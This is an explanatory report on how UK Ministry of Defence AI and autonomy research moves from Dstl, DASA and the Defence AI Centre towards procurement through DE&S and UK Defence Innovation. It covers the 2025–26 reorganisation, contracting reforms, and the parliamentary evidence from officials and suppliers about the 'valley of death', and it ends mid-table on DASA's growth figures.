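# How AI research reaches UK defence procurement: DE&amp;S, Dstl, DASA and the Defence AI Centre

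## The organisations and the route from research to procurement

The United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence (MOD) pays for research into artificial intelligence and autonomous systems through the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), its own laboratory, and the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which ran funding competitions for companies and universities from 2016 until early 2026. It buys most of its equipment through Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S), an agency of nearly 12,000 people with its headquarters in Bristol. The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) has operated since 2022 with staff from both the research and buying sides. In 2025 the MOD put Dstl, DASA and DE&S under a single official, the National Armaments Director, and it has been merging and renaming their parts since.

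Officials have for some years used the term "pull-through" for turning a research result into equipment or software that the forces buy and use. The Ministry of Defence's *Science and Technology Strategy* describes supporting pull-through as one of the tasks of defence science. Pull-through tends to fail between a working prototype and a funded contract to produce and field it, a gap known informally as the "valley of death". The gap is due in large part to who holds the money and who can sign contracts.

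### Who pays and who signs

The government created Dstl in July 2001, when it part-privatised the older Defence Evaluation and Research Agency. For its first sixteen years Dstl was a trading fund, an agency funded by what it charges its customers. Since April 2017 its money has come from the defence budget, as Dstl (2025) recorded in its annual accounts. Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons* (2026), an anniversary history, put the staff at around 4,800 and the fields of work at more than twenty, including AI and robotics. The MOD's Chief Scientific Adviser sets the scientific direction, under the governance framework that Dstl (2025) published in March 2025. The adviser's staff allocate money across the core research programme and deal with Dstl, industry and universities day to day, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Science and Technology*. Dstl does part of the research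 itself and places contracts for the rest, buying knowledge, experiments and demonstrators.

DASA worked as a broker, turning government customers' problems into competitions in which inventors could bid. In its annual review for 2021–22, DASA (2022) counted nine themed competitions for customers including Dstl, the Home Office and the Royal Navy. It had also placed staff in the armed services and DE&S. Alice Loten, DASA's partner at DE&S, said part of her job was to make it easier for an innovation to be "efficiently pulled through to an in-service capability".

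DE&S manages the large contracts. In 2025–26 it placed 609 contracts, managed 2,555 in all, and spent £13.257 billion, split about evenly between new equipment and support for equipment already in use. According to Defence Equipment & Support's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the MOD delegated most of the equipment and support budget to the front-line commands (the Royal Navy, the Army, the Royal Air Force and the Cyber & Specialist Operations Command) rather than to DE&S. Each command signed a Command Acquisition and Support Plan with DE&S, a formal agreement on what the agency would buy for it, at what cost and by when.

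A production contract therefore needed both the command, which had the requirement and the budget, and DE&S, which had the commercial staff who could place the contract. A DE&S manager who admired a Dstl prototype normally had no budget of their own to buy it. From the 2026–27 financial year, the equipment budget passes from the commands, which held it throughout the period when DASA and the DAIC developed, to the National Armaments Director's organisation.

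DE&S spent only £4.9 million directly on work with Dstl in 2025–26, down from £7.8 million the year before. That understates the connection between them, probably by a lot, because DE&S's accounts cover only its own running costs. Any payment to Dstl from an equipment programme would appear in the MOD's accounts instead.

### Two ways of measuring progress

Researchers rate a technology's maturity by its technology readiness level (TRL), from 1 to 9. *Check if you're eligible for funding*, a guide from the British public research funder STFC, defines level 1 as basic principles observed and reported, level 2 as a formulated concept, level 3 as an experimental proof of concept, and level 4 as basic validation in a laboratory. Level 6 is a working prototype in a representative environment, and level 7 is a demonstration in operational conditions. At level 9, according to the US Government Accountability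 Office's *Appendix VIII*, the technology is part of a product that has worked in its intended setting.

Buyers instead measure progress by the MOD's acquisition cycle, CADMID (concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, in-service and disposal). The ministry's guidance, *The Acquisition Lifecycle* (2024), places the approval points, where a project is either allowed to continue or not, generally at either end of the assessment phase. It describes the cycle as broadly linear, but with frequent returns to earlier phases as a system changes.

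The two measures are independent. A device can be mature, at level 6, even though no command has opened a project for it.

DE&S had a team for this problem, the Future Capability Group, later called Future Capability Innovation. A briefing notice for industry from techUK, the technology trade association, described a group of about 100 people who reduced the technical risk in new equipment and worked up requirements "against the CADMID cycle", so that DE&S could later buy at scale. Savage (2022), reporting for the defence publisher Janes, put its budget at roughly £300 million over three years. According to Defence Equipment & Support's *Future Capability Innovation (FCI)*, Dstl, DASA and the commands' own innovation hubs were meant to experiment first, the team would then explore and accelerate the technology, and the core delivery teams of DE&S would take over for exploitation. The team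 did not do early science, but most of its work came before the concept phase.

"We bridge the infamous valley of death", the team's head, James Gavin, told a trade outlet in March 2025. On paper, one of the buying models he described does continue through to production. The MOD pays three companies to build a minimum viable product, keeps the best two to develop something deployable, and picks one for production at scale. But his main example shows the limit of what such a team could do alone. It had funded and tested heavy-lift drones with the Royal Navy, including aircraft from Malloy Aeronautics, and the MOD expected to turn the trials into a formal programme. DSEI Gateway's *Head of UK MoD’s FCI outlines plans, support for industry* (2025) reported that the programme still depended on a contract and on the outcome of the Strategic Defence Review, the government's reassessment of defence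 policy, published later that year.

### One competition, step by step

A DASA competition from the winter of 2025–26 shows where research funding ends. By then DASA was part of a larger body, UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), and used the joint name UKDI-DASA. The call, which officials explained in a webinar on 19 November 2025, offered £1 million across two challenges. One was for test equipment that can be taken to a ship, vehicle or aircraft, so that it need not leave operations to visit a test range. The other was for faster ways of assuring new equipment, which means gathering evidence that it is safe and does its job. An earlier round had paid for a platform that retests AI components when the forces move them to a new setting. DASA ran the competition, and UKDI-DASA stated in the launch notice that the money came from the MOD's Test and Evaluation Transformation Programme.

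UKDI-DASA's competition document, *Delivering Future Advantage Through Testing and Evaluation*, set a bid deadline of 20 January 2026 and planned for contracts to start in April. Assessors from the MOD, Dstl and the commands would score each bid, and a closed meeting called a Decision Conference would choose the winners. If a bid was good enough but there was no money left to fund it, UKDI-DASA would keep it on a list for 12 months and look for another funder in government. Winning projects could last at most 11 months and had to finish by 31 March 2027 at technology readiness level (TRL) 6.

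Officials expected bids of around £250,000, which would allow about four awards. The awards were contracts rather than grants. Each company quoted a firm price and had to deliver a working demonstration. The company kept its intellectual property, and the MOD gained rights to use it.

DASA's *Delivering Future Advantage Through Testing and Evaluation* webinar clarifications include a question about how likely the MOD was to buy a product once it had reached level 6. Officials replied, "We can't guarantee that we will procure it", but added that several routes existed and that interested customers would push for a purchase. Asked whether there would be real demand for a mobile test system, they answered "Absolutely" and pointed to earlier systems that MOD teams were already using.

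If a company wins £250,000 for an AI testing tool and demonstrates it on time in March 2027, several further steps must follow, none of which the £1 million covers.

1. Somebody has to turn the prototype into a product. UKDI-DASA's own examples of the remaining work were scaling up for manufacture, cyber security, fitting the device to existing technology, and making it stand up to operating conditions. Bidders had to outline these next stages, but the rules asked for the outline "un-costed", so the MOD would reach the end of the contract without a price for what comes next. The company pays, or the test programme does if it chooses to.
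2. The tool needs an owner. UKDI-DASA listed three possibilities: the test programme develops it further, the MOD's central testing provision adopts it if it is useful across land, sea and air, or a single unit or front-line command takes it on. Dstl's "Range of the Future" project might also pick it up, which would keep it in the hands of researchers for a while longer.
3. For many uses a safety regulator has to accept the evidence. For aircraft and drones this is the Military Aviation Authority.
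4. The owner has to write a requirement and find room for it in a budget. If the purchase becomes a project in its own right, it enters the CADMID cycle and meets the approval points there.
5. Only then can a commercial team place a production contract, normally in DE&S or what has succeeded it, and somebody has to fund support for as long as the tool stays in use.

This is a favourable case, since the programme that paid for the prototypes is also likely to use them. Other competitions fund work at a much earlier stage. In July 2026 UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) opened *Novel Autonomy and Robotics (Phase 1)*, a call for Dstl's autonomy programme with £600,000 in total and a limit of £60,000 per bid. Projects start at TRL 1 or 2, last no more than three months and must advance at least one level. A project that meets those terms may end at TRL 2 or 3, with most of the scale still ahead of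 it. A second phase of about the same total value may follow.

### The Defence AI Centre

The government announced the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre (DAIC) in its 2021 Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, and the centre reached initial operating capability in April 2022. The DAIC describes itself as a federation, with a core team from DE&S's Future Capability Group, Dstl's division for cyber and information systems, and Defence Digital, which ran the MOD's information technology. It has no large workforce of its own. It promotes AI across the department, offers common tools and expertise, and helps to develop and scale projects.

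The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) stated that "There is no single overall owner for AI in Defence". The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) was the focal point for research and technical questions, and a separate policy unit set the rules for using AI. Most delivery was to belong to individual budget holders or equipment programmes, so the DAIC was never the main buyer of military AI. The strategy also divided the technology by maturity. "AI Now" meant methods ready for use with little adaptation, and "AI Next" meant cutting-edge research, where Dstl led the demonstrators.

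The Defence AI Centre had two parts. Dstl led the experimentation hub, DAIC-X, which dates from 2021 and quickly builds and tests new concepts. DAIC Ops, under Defence Digital and DE&S, was to integrate the results and scale them for operational use. In early 2023 Dstl sought one supplier to serve both parts for two years, through a Crown Commercial Service tender called *Defence AI Centre Agile Delivery Partner*. The contract had a limit of £25 million, which could rise to £45 million, but Dstl did not commit to spending any of it. The first task was worth £1.2 million. The work ran from discovery to live service, and the MOD owned the intellectual property from the concepts DAIC-X had already produced, so a later team could reuse them. Because software has no manufacturing stage, an AI application could in principle go from idea to user under this Dstl contract. The tender sets out the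 intended arrangement but does not record how many concepts reached service.

Earlier-stage research takes place at a centre that Dstl opened in July 2022 with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022) listed the centre's subjects, including training machines on very little data, AI in war games, and the limits of AI models. The MOD's Chief Scientific Adviser funded the centre.

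The shared core team was the formal link between AI research and DE&S. It put Dstl's researchers and DE&S's robotics specialists in one organisation but gave them no equipment budget. If a concept needed hardware in quantity, a command still had to be willing to pay for it.

### Who went where

The reorganisation, which ministers justified mainly by speed and simplicity, went in four steps.

- **March 2025.** The MOD set up the National Armaments Director Group (NAD Group) to bring science, procurement, infrastructure and support under one head. DE&S and Dstl joined it that April.
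- **1 July 2025.** UKDI opened with a protected budget of at least £400 million a year and a year in which to become fully operational. As announced in UK Defence Innovation's *A new era for Defence Innovation*, it took in DASA, the Defence Innovation Unit, the commands' innovation hubs and Future Capability Innovation. The Defence Innovation Unit had sat in the MOD's head office and Future Capability Innovation in DE&S, according to techUK's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025).
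- **2 February 2026.** The MOD retired the DASA brand and gave all its work to UKDI. The defence minister Luke Pollard (2026), in *Defence*, a written answer to Parliament, put the number of projects DASA had funded by then at 1,715.
- **1 April 2026.** DE&S completed its integration into the NAD Group, which renamed most of its parts. Dstl and UKDI now sit together in National Armaments Innovation, and Defence Digital has become National Armaments Digital and Data.

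Future Capability Innovation is the later name of the Future Capability Group. Gavin, who led the team under both names, explained that the name changed as it absorbed other DE&S teams that did similar work. The agency's magazine, Desider (2024), was already using the newer name in May 2024, while DE&S's web page on the team uses both. The move to UKDI took the team out of DE&S. If the DAIC federation still works as its web page describes, DE&S's share of the DAIC's core staff moved with the team. That page still uses the old names Defence Digital and Future Capability Group. techUK reported that the Defence Investment Plan, the MOD's spending plan of June 2026, confirmed the DAIC as the lasting centre for AI delivery.

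The MOD is keeping DE&S as an executive agency through 2026–27, and its longer-term status is under review. Its staff keep their terms of employment, and its delegated powers remain in force within the old boundary. Its work now falls under the new business areas. Core Delivery, which ran the main equipment programmes, is now National Armaments Materiel.

Dstl's future looked less certain for a time after the Strategic Defence Review proposed a new Defence Research and Evaluation organisation and left open whether it should carry the Dstl brand. In *Defence*, a written answer from September 2025, Pollard (2025) told Parliament that the MOD had not yet decided how to set the organisation up, and that Dstl's status as an arm's-length body was under review. When Dstl marked its 25th anniversary in the summer of 2026, it still had its own name and chief executive, and was part of the NAD Group.

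## The government's case: merge the innovation bodies and contract faster

Ministers and senior officials say good military technology has stalled in Britain because the MOD had too many separate innovation units, put almost every purchase through the same slow process, and gave its staff little to gain from taking a risk. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for "radical root-and-branch reform" of procurement and more money for innovation. A month later ministers told Parliament, in *Defence Reform* (2025), that UKDI would turn the existing units into "a single coherent system".

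Rupert Pearce, the National Armaments Director, made the fullest public case for the changes on 17 June 2026, when he gave evidence to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee (*SDR implementation*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). He had taken the post in October 2025 after a career in law, venture capital and the space industry. The hearing was friendly, and its chair, Lord Robertson, had led the Review.

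### What officials think goes wrong

*Same, Same but Different?* (2025), by two researchers at the defence think tank RUSI, also found that the innovation units were scattered across the front-line commands, the MOD's head office, Dstl, DE&S, the Department for Business and Trade and the research funder UKRI. Some put soldiers in touch with product developers, some worked like start-up incubators, and others matched state-funded research to companies. The researchers thought a merged body would give companies and investors a clear point of contact and a better idea of what the MOD wants.

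On slow contracting, Jim Carter, who runs the commercial side of Pearce's group, told the Lords that the MOD was moving away from "one size fits all". Delays harm small firms most. According to RUSI, a defence project can take five or six years from bid to delivery, longer than start-ups' usual funding cycles, so a company may fail before the MOD first pays it.

Pearce's third complaint was about a culture in which officials tried to remove all risk from procurement. He said this made purchases slower and sometimes more expensive, and the risk came back to the MOD anyway whenever a supplier failed. He also urged speed because the reviewers thought in 2025 that the forces had ten years to transform themselves, and the MOD now thinks it may have five.

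Officials have given very different accounts of how the old system performed. Pearce told the Lords that 68% of the MOD's 60 hardest projects were on budget, against under 50% in a well-known international dataset of megaprojects. Less than two weeks later the Defence Secretary, Dan Jarvis, wrote in the foreword to the UK government's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) that 47 of the 49 major projects the government inherited had been late or over budget. The figures refer to different dates and perhaps different baselines, since a project can return to "on budget" when officials reset its budget. Both are also about projects such as frigates and armoured vehicles, so they are weak evidence of what happens to a £250,000 AI prototype.

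### From the laboratory to the delivery team

Pearce described a chain of organisations, all now under him, that should carry an idea from research to purchase.

1. Dstl does the early science.
2. UKDI takes over at the middle technology readiness levels and continues until a product is ready to buy. It works with the commands' own innovation teams, so that a company tests its product on real users.
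3. The Defence Investment Unit (a new finance team, not the Defence Innovation Unit that UKDI absorbed) introduces the company to venture capital funds, banks and other investors, so that its growth does not depend wholly on MOD money.
4. Delivery teams, most of them from the former DE&S, place the production contract and manage support.

A new design office called Plans and Portfolios sits between the military and the delivery teams. DE&S used to receive a detailed specification, often from a single command, and buy what it described. Now the military is supposed to bring a problem, and the design office works out with industry how to solve it, including with something already on sale. This may matter more for research than the mergers do, because the office has a chance to consider an existing prototype before a specification rules it out. The office is very new, and held its first quarterly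 portfolio review on the afternoon Pearce gave evidence.

UKDI has a ring-fenced budget of £400 million a year, or £1.6 billion over the four years to 2029–30. Core science and technology gets another £2.1 billion over the same period. UKDI has set up regional teams to look for promising small firms and university spin-outs, and a Rapid Innovation Team that applies commercially available technology to urgent military problems.

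The UK government said in June 2026 that UKDI had spent more than £142 million on drones and anti-drone weapons over the previous year (*Europe's largest drone testing centre opens in Swindon to boost defence innovation*, 2026). If all of that came from the ring-fenced budget, it was over a third of the annual amount. UKDI spent it on scaling up production, so it is already working much closer to manufacture than DASA usually did. But production money can go to companies that developed their drones without help from Dstl or DASA, so the total does not show how much of the spending followed from MOD research.

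Pearce's examples were about finding companies. UKDI ran a competition for a low-cost cruise missile, Project Brakestop, with a deliberately loose specification. Twenty-five companies came forward, only one of which the MOD already knew. UKDI cut them to seven and then three, paying them at each stage, and within six months three companies were on the firing range. At a separate event, ten young companies pitched to 150 venture capital firms, and all ten found funding. These are good signs for the middle of the chain, but Pearce did not mention a production order from either.

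The Review also called for the MOD to spend at least 10% of its equipment procurement budget on novel technologies each year. The UK government plans to exceed that, with 12% in 2026–27 (£2.1 billion) and 16% in 2029–30. Planned spending on AI and autonomy rises from £380 million to £1.3 billion over the same period. UKDI's £400 million is less than a fifth of the 2026–27 total, so other parts of the MOD will have to buy most of the new technology. The largest category in 2026–27 is "Other", at £910 million, which makes it hard to judge how strictly the MOD defines "novel".

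The investment plan set 1 July 2026 as the date for UKDI to become fully operational, but the MOD does not appear to have announced that UKDI met it. The post above UKDI stayed open until 28 October. The MOD then named Anthony Reeves, from the consultancy Deloitte, as its first Director General Innovation, in charge of UKDI, Dstl, the Defence Investment Unit and a new centre for uncrewed systems, as reported in EconoTimes' *UK Names Anthony Reeves to Lead National Armaments Innovation Area* (2026).

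### Three speeds of buying

The second part of the government's plan is segmented procurement, which the MOD launched on 1 April 2026. It sorts equipment purchases into three groups and sets a target time for awarding contracts in each. The targets come from the Review.

- **Major platforms**, such as warships and combat aircraft, have two years to a first contract.
- **Modular upgrades**, which add new parts or software to equipment the forces already have, get one year.
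- **Rapid commercial exploitation**, for technology that companies already sell or can quickly adapt, gets three months.

The earlier average for contracts above £20 million was 6.5 years, but officials do not all start from the same figure. Jeremy Pocklington, the MOD's Permanent Secretary, wrote to MPs on 2 July 2026 about cutting the time for major platforms from six years to two, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Ministry of Defence* (2026). Two weeks later, Pearce told MPs that the change was from four years to two (Public Accounts Committee, *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan*, 2026). Carter had given the Lords a headline target of cutting time to contract by two-thirds, which fits the six-year figure but not the four-year one, since going from four years to two would only halve the time.

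Much of the time saved is supposed to come from faster approvals. The MOD plans to replace several approval points with one and give officials at lower levels more authority to decide. Within the three groups it is also introducing "commercial pathways", ready-made approaches for particular kinds of purchase, such as digital products or contracts with small firms. By June 2026 it had launched six of a planned nine. Teams had declared that they were using a pathway for more than 300 procurements, and in May they did so for over 70% of procurements. Since teams choose a pathway for themselves, those figures measure take-up, not time saved. Carter said that purchases on the pathway for simple purchases took an average of about 60 days to reach contract.

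Staffing could hinder these reforms. Pearce told MPs that his group was "routinely under-resourced" and that attempting too much had "gummed up" the system. The MOD intends to cut its civil service workforce costs by at least 10% by 2030 and is relying on automation and simpler processes to make up for the cuts.

Time to contract is a narrow measure because it covers only the period from the start of a procurement to the contract's signature. It leaves out the years of research beforehand and the manufacture, testing and training afterwards. If nobody decides to buy a prototype, no procurement begins, so the prototype cannot make the average worse. The MOD could therefore meet all three targets while as many of Dstl's results went unused as before.

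### Early results

Commercial X, a small team that buys digital products in contracts of up to £50 million, has the longest record. The Ministry of Defence says it uses "new freedoms and a different approach to risk". Pearce said the team was told "Rules don't apply. See what happens", and he is now wondering what would happen at £100 million.

In his letter, Pocklington credited Commercial X with 970 contracts since 2023. The average time to award was 50 days in 2025–26, down from 57 the year before, and the MOD put the financial benefit at £121 million. Carter gave the Lords similar figures in June: about 940 contracts and 54 days, with two-thirds of the contracts going to small and medium-sized firms. But on 16 July, giving evidence alongside Pocklington, Pearce told the Public Accounts Committee that the average Commercial X procurement took "four to six months", which is two to four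 times as long. The officials may have been measuring from different points, perhaps from a user's first request in one case and from when the team went to market in the other. Pocklington's figure is the better one to use because he gave it in writing and for a stated year.

Fifty days is fast by MOD standards. But Commercial X was already working in 2023, two years before the NAD Group and UKDI existed, so its record is evidence for looser contracting rules but not for or against merging the innovation bodies. Commercial X also buys digital products of limited value, which should be quicker to contract for than a ship. A fairer comparison would be with similar digital purchases by the MOD's ordinary teams. Pearce said Commercial X had "slashed" the time but gave no earlier figure.

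Carter's two examples of equipment were DragonFire and Skyhammer. DragonFire is a laser weapon that costs about £10 a shot. Its commercial team questioned the requirements and worked with industry from early on, and contracting took five months. The MOD expects to fit the first one to a Type 45 destroyer in 2027, five years ahead of the original plan. This is a case of pull-through, because DragonFire grew out of a demonstrator that the MOD ordered in 2017. It also shows that contracting can be a small part of the process, at five months of the roughly ten years from demonstrator to ship. The research behind DragonFire was in high-energy lasers, not AI.

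The MOD bought and fielded Skyhammer, an anti-drone system from the British company Cambridge Aerospace, within four weeks in April 2026. Four weeks is too short to develop a weapon, so the company must have had a nearly finished product before the MOD ordered it. Carter did not explain who had paid for the development, or whether any of it began as AI research. Skyhammer is good evidence that the MOD can buy quickly from a newer supplier, but neither example is much evidence that the MOD can bring its own AI research into service.

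### The comparison with Ukraine

Officials often cite their experience of arming Ukraine. Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly, who runs the former DE&S's main equipment programmes, told the International Relations and Defence Committee that the same teams buy for Ukraine and for British forces, and may work on a Ukrainian order at "breakneck speed" one day and a British one at the usual pace the next. Because the teams are the same, she and Pearce conclude that the spending controls and the process must cause the delay.

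The argument is good, and a large volume of purchases supports it. Taskforce Kindred is the MOD's unit for equipping Ukraine, and Reilly's staff procure about 95% of what it delivers. In May 2026 the MOD announced 120,000 drones for Ukraine over the following year. One peer, Baroness Fraser, understood that Britain had bought only about 3,000 for itself since 2024. Reilly did not dispute the number, but answered that Britain needs the ability to design and make new drones quickly more than it needs "a standing army of drones".

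Reilly also volunteered the main weakness in the comparison. She said she had "deliberately" left safety out of her list of risks because a country at war worries far less about the safety of the equipment it receives. The MOD spends a lot of time making sure that equipment for British personnel is safe, so some of the extra time on British orders goes on safety rather than bureaucracy. Neither she nor Pearce estimated how much of the difference safety accounts for.

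Purchases for Ukraine are also more urgent, a difference the officials did not emphasise. Britain spends £3 billion a year on military support for Ukraine, and the Ukrainian army wants the equipment immediately, whereas a Dstl prototype usually has no such customer. The fast British purchases seem to have been urgent too. Air Marshal Tim Jones, who oversees planning for future equipment, told the Public Accounts Committee that the Royal Navy had received new minehunting equipment for the Strait of Hormuz within weeks in 2026. The forces needed that equipment urgently. The purchases for Ukraine show that the MOD's buyers can work quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that lighter rules alone would speed up the purchase of a technology that no commander is waiting for.

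### Could merging do harm?

The RUSI researchers welcomed a more coherent system but warned that "centralisation can also be a threat to innovation". Separate units can back different ideas from different companies. If one body coordinates everything, an early choice can commit the whole MOD to a single approach that is expensive to reverse. Duplication between separate units wastes money, but it also gives the MOD alternatives if one approach fails. The researchers expected some resistance from the parts of the MOD that would have to give up their experts.

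They made the best counter-argument themselves. Civil servants follow the existing procurement process because the MOD rewards them for it, and few have any interest in making it more flexible. A small innovation unit cannot change that, but a larger one with a serious budget and a place near the top of the department might. They also advised letting UKDI tolerate some waste among its hubs while using its size to tackle the problems the hubs share.

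The MOD does not seem to have replied to RUSI directly, but Pearce's evidence contains a partial answer. He described the Navy's NavyX, the Army's Rapstone and the RAF's Rapid Capabilities Office as teams within the commands, and praised them for "throwing jelly at the wall and seeing what sticks". He said UKDI's job was to bring them money and expertise. Rapstone is also getting an extra £50 million over 12 months to supply soldiers with small drones. The July 2025 announcement said UKDI would take in the commands' innovation hubs, among other units, so the merger has gone less far than it suggested. That should ease RUSI's worry about a single point of failure. It also weakens the claim that companies now face one system, because an inventor with a drone for the Army may still have to persuade both UKDI and Rapstone.

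Pearce's favourite success, Commercial X, supports the same conclusion. It is a small team working outside the normal rules, and he told the Lords that freeing "little pieces of the organisation" was one way to change the rest. That is an argument for giving some teams protected exceptions to the rules, which a department could do without merging anything.

The Review called for targets for pull-through, which would test the reforms more directly than contracting times. Neither the July 2025 statement that launched UKDI nor the investment plan's chapter on science and innovation sets any. The 10% target for novel technology measures spending, regardless of who did the research. When Baroness Prashar asked Pearce how he would measure UKDI's success, he talked about the investor event, the missile competition and the size of the budget. Earlier in the hearing, he had said that he did not yet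 have satisfactory performance measures for the NAD Group as a whole, and that the system he was bringing in usually takes a year or more to settle. The MOD has promised Parliament an annual report on how it is carrying out the investment plan, with the first due by July 2027.

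## The suppliers' case: prototypes stall because no funded buyer is waiting

Small companies and their trade bodies mostly welcomed the merger of the innovation units, and techUK had argued for one for years. But they worry that a company may now find the right office more quickly and still discover, once its prototype works, that nobody in the MOD has set aside money to buy it. Fred Sugden, who leads techUK's defence work, raised this in March 2026 at the Defence Committee's *Impact of the delay to the Defence Investment Plan on industry* (2026) hearing. He thought UKDI would succeed if it had a procurement route that could get money to companies and a "demand signal", the industry's term for a firm indication of what the MOD will buy.

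### How a company runs out of money

*How To Start a Defence Tech Startup in the UK* (Ruh Hussain, 2026) gives the fullest account of why prototypes stall. In the typical case described by Hussain, an investor who used to work on the buying side of the MOD, a company completes a small contract for an innovation unit and its prototype does well in trials with soldiers, but the customer then stays silent for eighteen months. Hussain finds this pattern all too familiar in Britain but took it from a venture capital firm's guide to German procurement, so the eighteen-month figure is not a British measurement.

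Innovation units have small budgets that they can spend quickly. Production money comes from much larger budgets, which different officials plan years ahead, so a product that did not exist when they drew up the plan has no budget line. Parliament also votes the MOD's money a year at a time, and the department can carry only a limited amount of unspent money past 31 March. An official with money to spare in February cannot easily keep it for a prototype that will be ready in June. DASA's testing competition had to finish by 31 March 2027, the last day of a financial year, so even a buyer who liked the results would probably need money from the next year's budget.

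Meanwhile the company has wages to pay. As a rough illustration, £250,000 covers ten engineers on £60,000 a year for five months.

Hussain advises founders that every sale depends on four people. The end user can vouch that the product is useful, and the "problem owner", normally someone senior in the forces or the civil service, ranks the problem against others. A budget holder must find the money in the current year, and a commercial officer chooses which contract to use for the purchase. In trials, a company mostly meets the end user. Hussain thinks a founder who has met only that person "has not yet started selling", and recommends naming the follow-on contract in every innovation bid.

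Moving the equipment budget to the NAD Group from 2026–27 could help, because it puts the innovation money and most of the production money under one official. But the production budget is still planned years ahead, and the user, problem owner and budget holder are still different people.

Hussain would gain if the MOD bought more from start-ups, and the article advises founders without counting how many fail this way. One of its figures helps to distinguish a shortage of finance from a shortage of orders. Between January and September 2026, investors put $7.4 billion into European defence start-ups, nearly triple the total for 2025, yet most of the founders Hussain meets still have no substantial contract. Investors seem willing to pay for development, at least for the companies they favour. *Unlocking SME Potential In Defence* (2026), a report from Babcock, one of the MOD's large contractors,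 recommended patient finance and private co-investment to close the valley of death. That funding would keep a company going for longer, but the company would still need a customer.

### What Parliament heard about AI companies

The Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (January 2025) reached much the same diagnosis. The MPs concluded that the MOD was good at supporting experiments and prototypes but struggled to turn them into equipment in service. They also concluded that the MOD had not told industry clearly enough what AI it wanted, and that smaller companies had no clear route to a sale. The MOD's AI "playbook", published in February 2024, listed six kinds of problem that AI might solve, but the committee thought it too vague for an investor to act on.

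Simona Soare of Lancaster University told the inquiry that start-ups need regular injections of work or cash, and that the MOD often moved too slowly to provide them. Another witness, Keith Dear, wanted the MOD to be a "first customer" whose early order would carry a company across the gap. In written submissions, an academic and the investment firm Air Street Capital told the committee that very few small companies with DASA money had gone on to reach a larger commercial scale, but the committee gave no count to support this. In a passage quoted in The Stack's *MPs tell UK military to adopt fail fast mindset*, the committee also found few examples of defence AI getting past small-scale experiments and into use, though it did not count the systems in service. Three months later a defence minister, Lord Coaker, told Parliament that the MOD had more than 400 AI-related projects and programmes.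 That figure can be consistent with the committee's finding, since a project may not have produced a system in use.

Most of this evidence dates from early 2024, before UKDI existed, but the complaint is older. Andrew Kinniburgh, who runs the trade body Make UK Defence, told peers at the AI in Weapons Systems Committee's 2023 session, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, that DASA was nimble and friendly to small firms. He called the front-line commands' own innovation units "largely impenetrable". So companies could reach the research side quite easily but had trouble reaching the people closer to the equipment money. He suggested linking DASA, the commands and DE&S's Future Capability Group, which is close to what ministers later did.

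The Defence Committee's main remedy was a fund, inside the existing procurement budget, for scaling up successful prototypes. It published the government's reply, *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence*, on 4 April 2025. The Strategic Defence Review then recommended something similar, a protected Defence AI Investment Fund. In October 2025 Pollard told Parliament that the MOD had made good progress on the fund's components and would announce its scope in the Defence Investment Plan. techUK's summary of the published plan lists no fund of that name, but it includes £100 million for Taskforce RAID, a new unit under the Chief of the Defence Staff that will run AI projects in sprints of six to nine months. If it can pay for a system after the sprint that proves it works, the taskforce would be close to the funded buyer that the suppliers want.

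Parliament's research office, POST, published a briefing on defence research, POSTnote 766, in April 2026. According to the summary in WiredGov's *Research and development (R&D) for UK defence* (2026), the MOD spent £3.1 billion on research and development in 2024–25, about 5% of its budget. The briefing describes the valley of death as a particular problem for small firms, which may struggle to fund their growth, and lists unclear government demand as one of the causes. But it also lists several causes that a funded buyer would not remove: skills shortages, a tendency to over-develop technology, complicated subcontracting, and older systems that are hard to connect to anything new.

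### The late investment plan

The MOD had led companies to expect the Defence Investment Plan in autumn 2025 but did not publish it until 30 June 2026. The delay was something like a natural test of the suppliers' theory, because the innovation bodies had already merged but the demand signal was still missing.

Four trade bodies described the results to the Defence Committee in March. Samira Braund of ADS, the aerospace and defence association, said that even small contracts needed approval at the most senior level, and that some small firms had left the sector or closed. Kinniburgh described an electronics manufacturer with 30 employees whose owner was deciding whether to go into administration while the firm still had cash or keep paying wages in the hope that the plan would bring work. A techUK member on a digital programme with frozen funding had put three small suppliers at risk. Some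 suppliers' quotes were valid for only a month, so a stalled purchase cost more when it restarted.

Officials replied that they were still signing contracts, about 1,200 of them, though Braund said the industry did not know their value. The trade bodies' evidence was also thin in places. Kinniburgh knew of no survey of job losses, and he blamed the failure of small companies, such as a heat-treatment firm he named, mainly on energy prices. Sugden had no evidence that techUK had lost members to other countries. All four bodies exist to promote their members' interests, which include more defence orders. Still, the Public Accounts Committee also concluded that the delay had damaged suppliers, especially small ones, and gave the MOD two weeks to explain what it was doing for them, according to Beyond the Vote's *MoD follow-up Spring 2026* (2026).

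The delay shows that small firms suffer when orders stop. It explains less about why prototypes stall, since they were stalling well before 2025 and may continue to now that the plan is out. Braund expected funding to start only in 2027. In May 2026 Pollard told Parliament that officials were still developing the policy behind the pledge to spend 10% of the equipment budget on novel technology. After the plan came out, techUK asked the MOD to turn it into "programmes of record", established programmes with their own budgets, so that techUK's members could see a route to a sale.

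### DASA's record and the missing number

One way to test the suppliers' claim is to count how many of the 1,715 projects DASA funded produced something the forces later bought. Pollard gave Parliament that total, along with the Scottish share of 146 projects worth £30.6 million, an average of about £210,000 each. No one asked him how many projects led to a purchase, and the MOD does not appear to have published a pull-through rate for DASA, Dstl or the DAIC. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, is due to report on drone procurement in spring 2027 and may provide some figures for that field.

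DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator Growth Impact Report 2025* (2025) examines the growth of 461 small and medium-sized British firms that had received DASA support since 2016. The data company Beauhurst traced the firms using its own records of investment and the accounts they file at Companies House.

| Measure | Beauhurst's figure | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Equity investment after DASA funding, 2016–2024 | £592 million | 107 of the 461 firms raised it; one medical diagnostics company raised £109 million |
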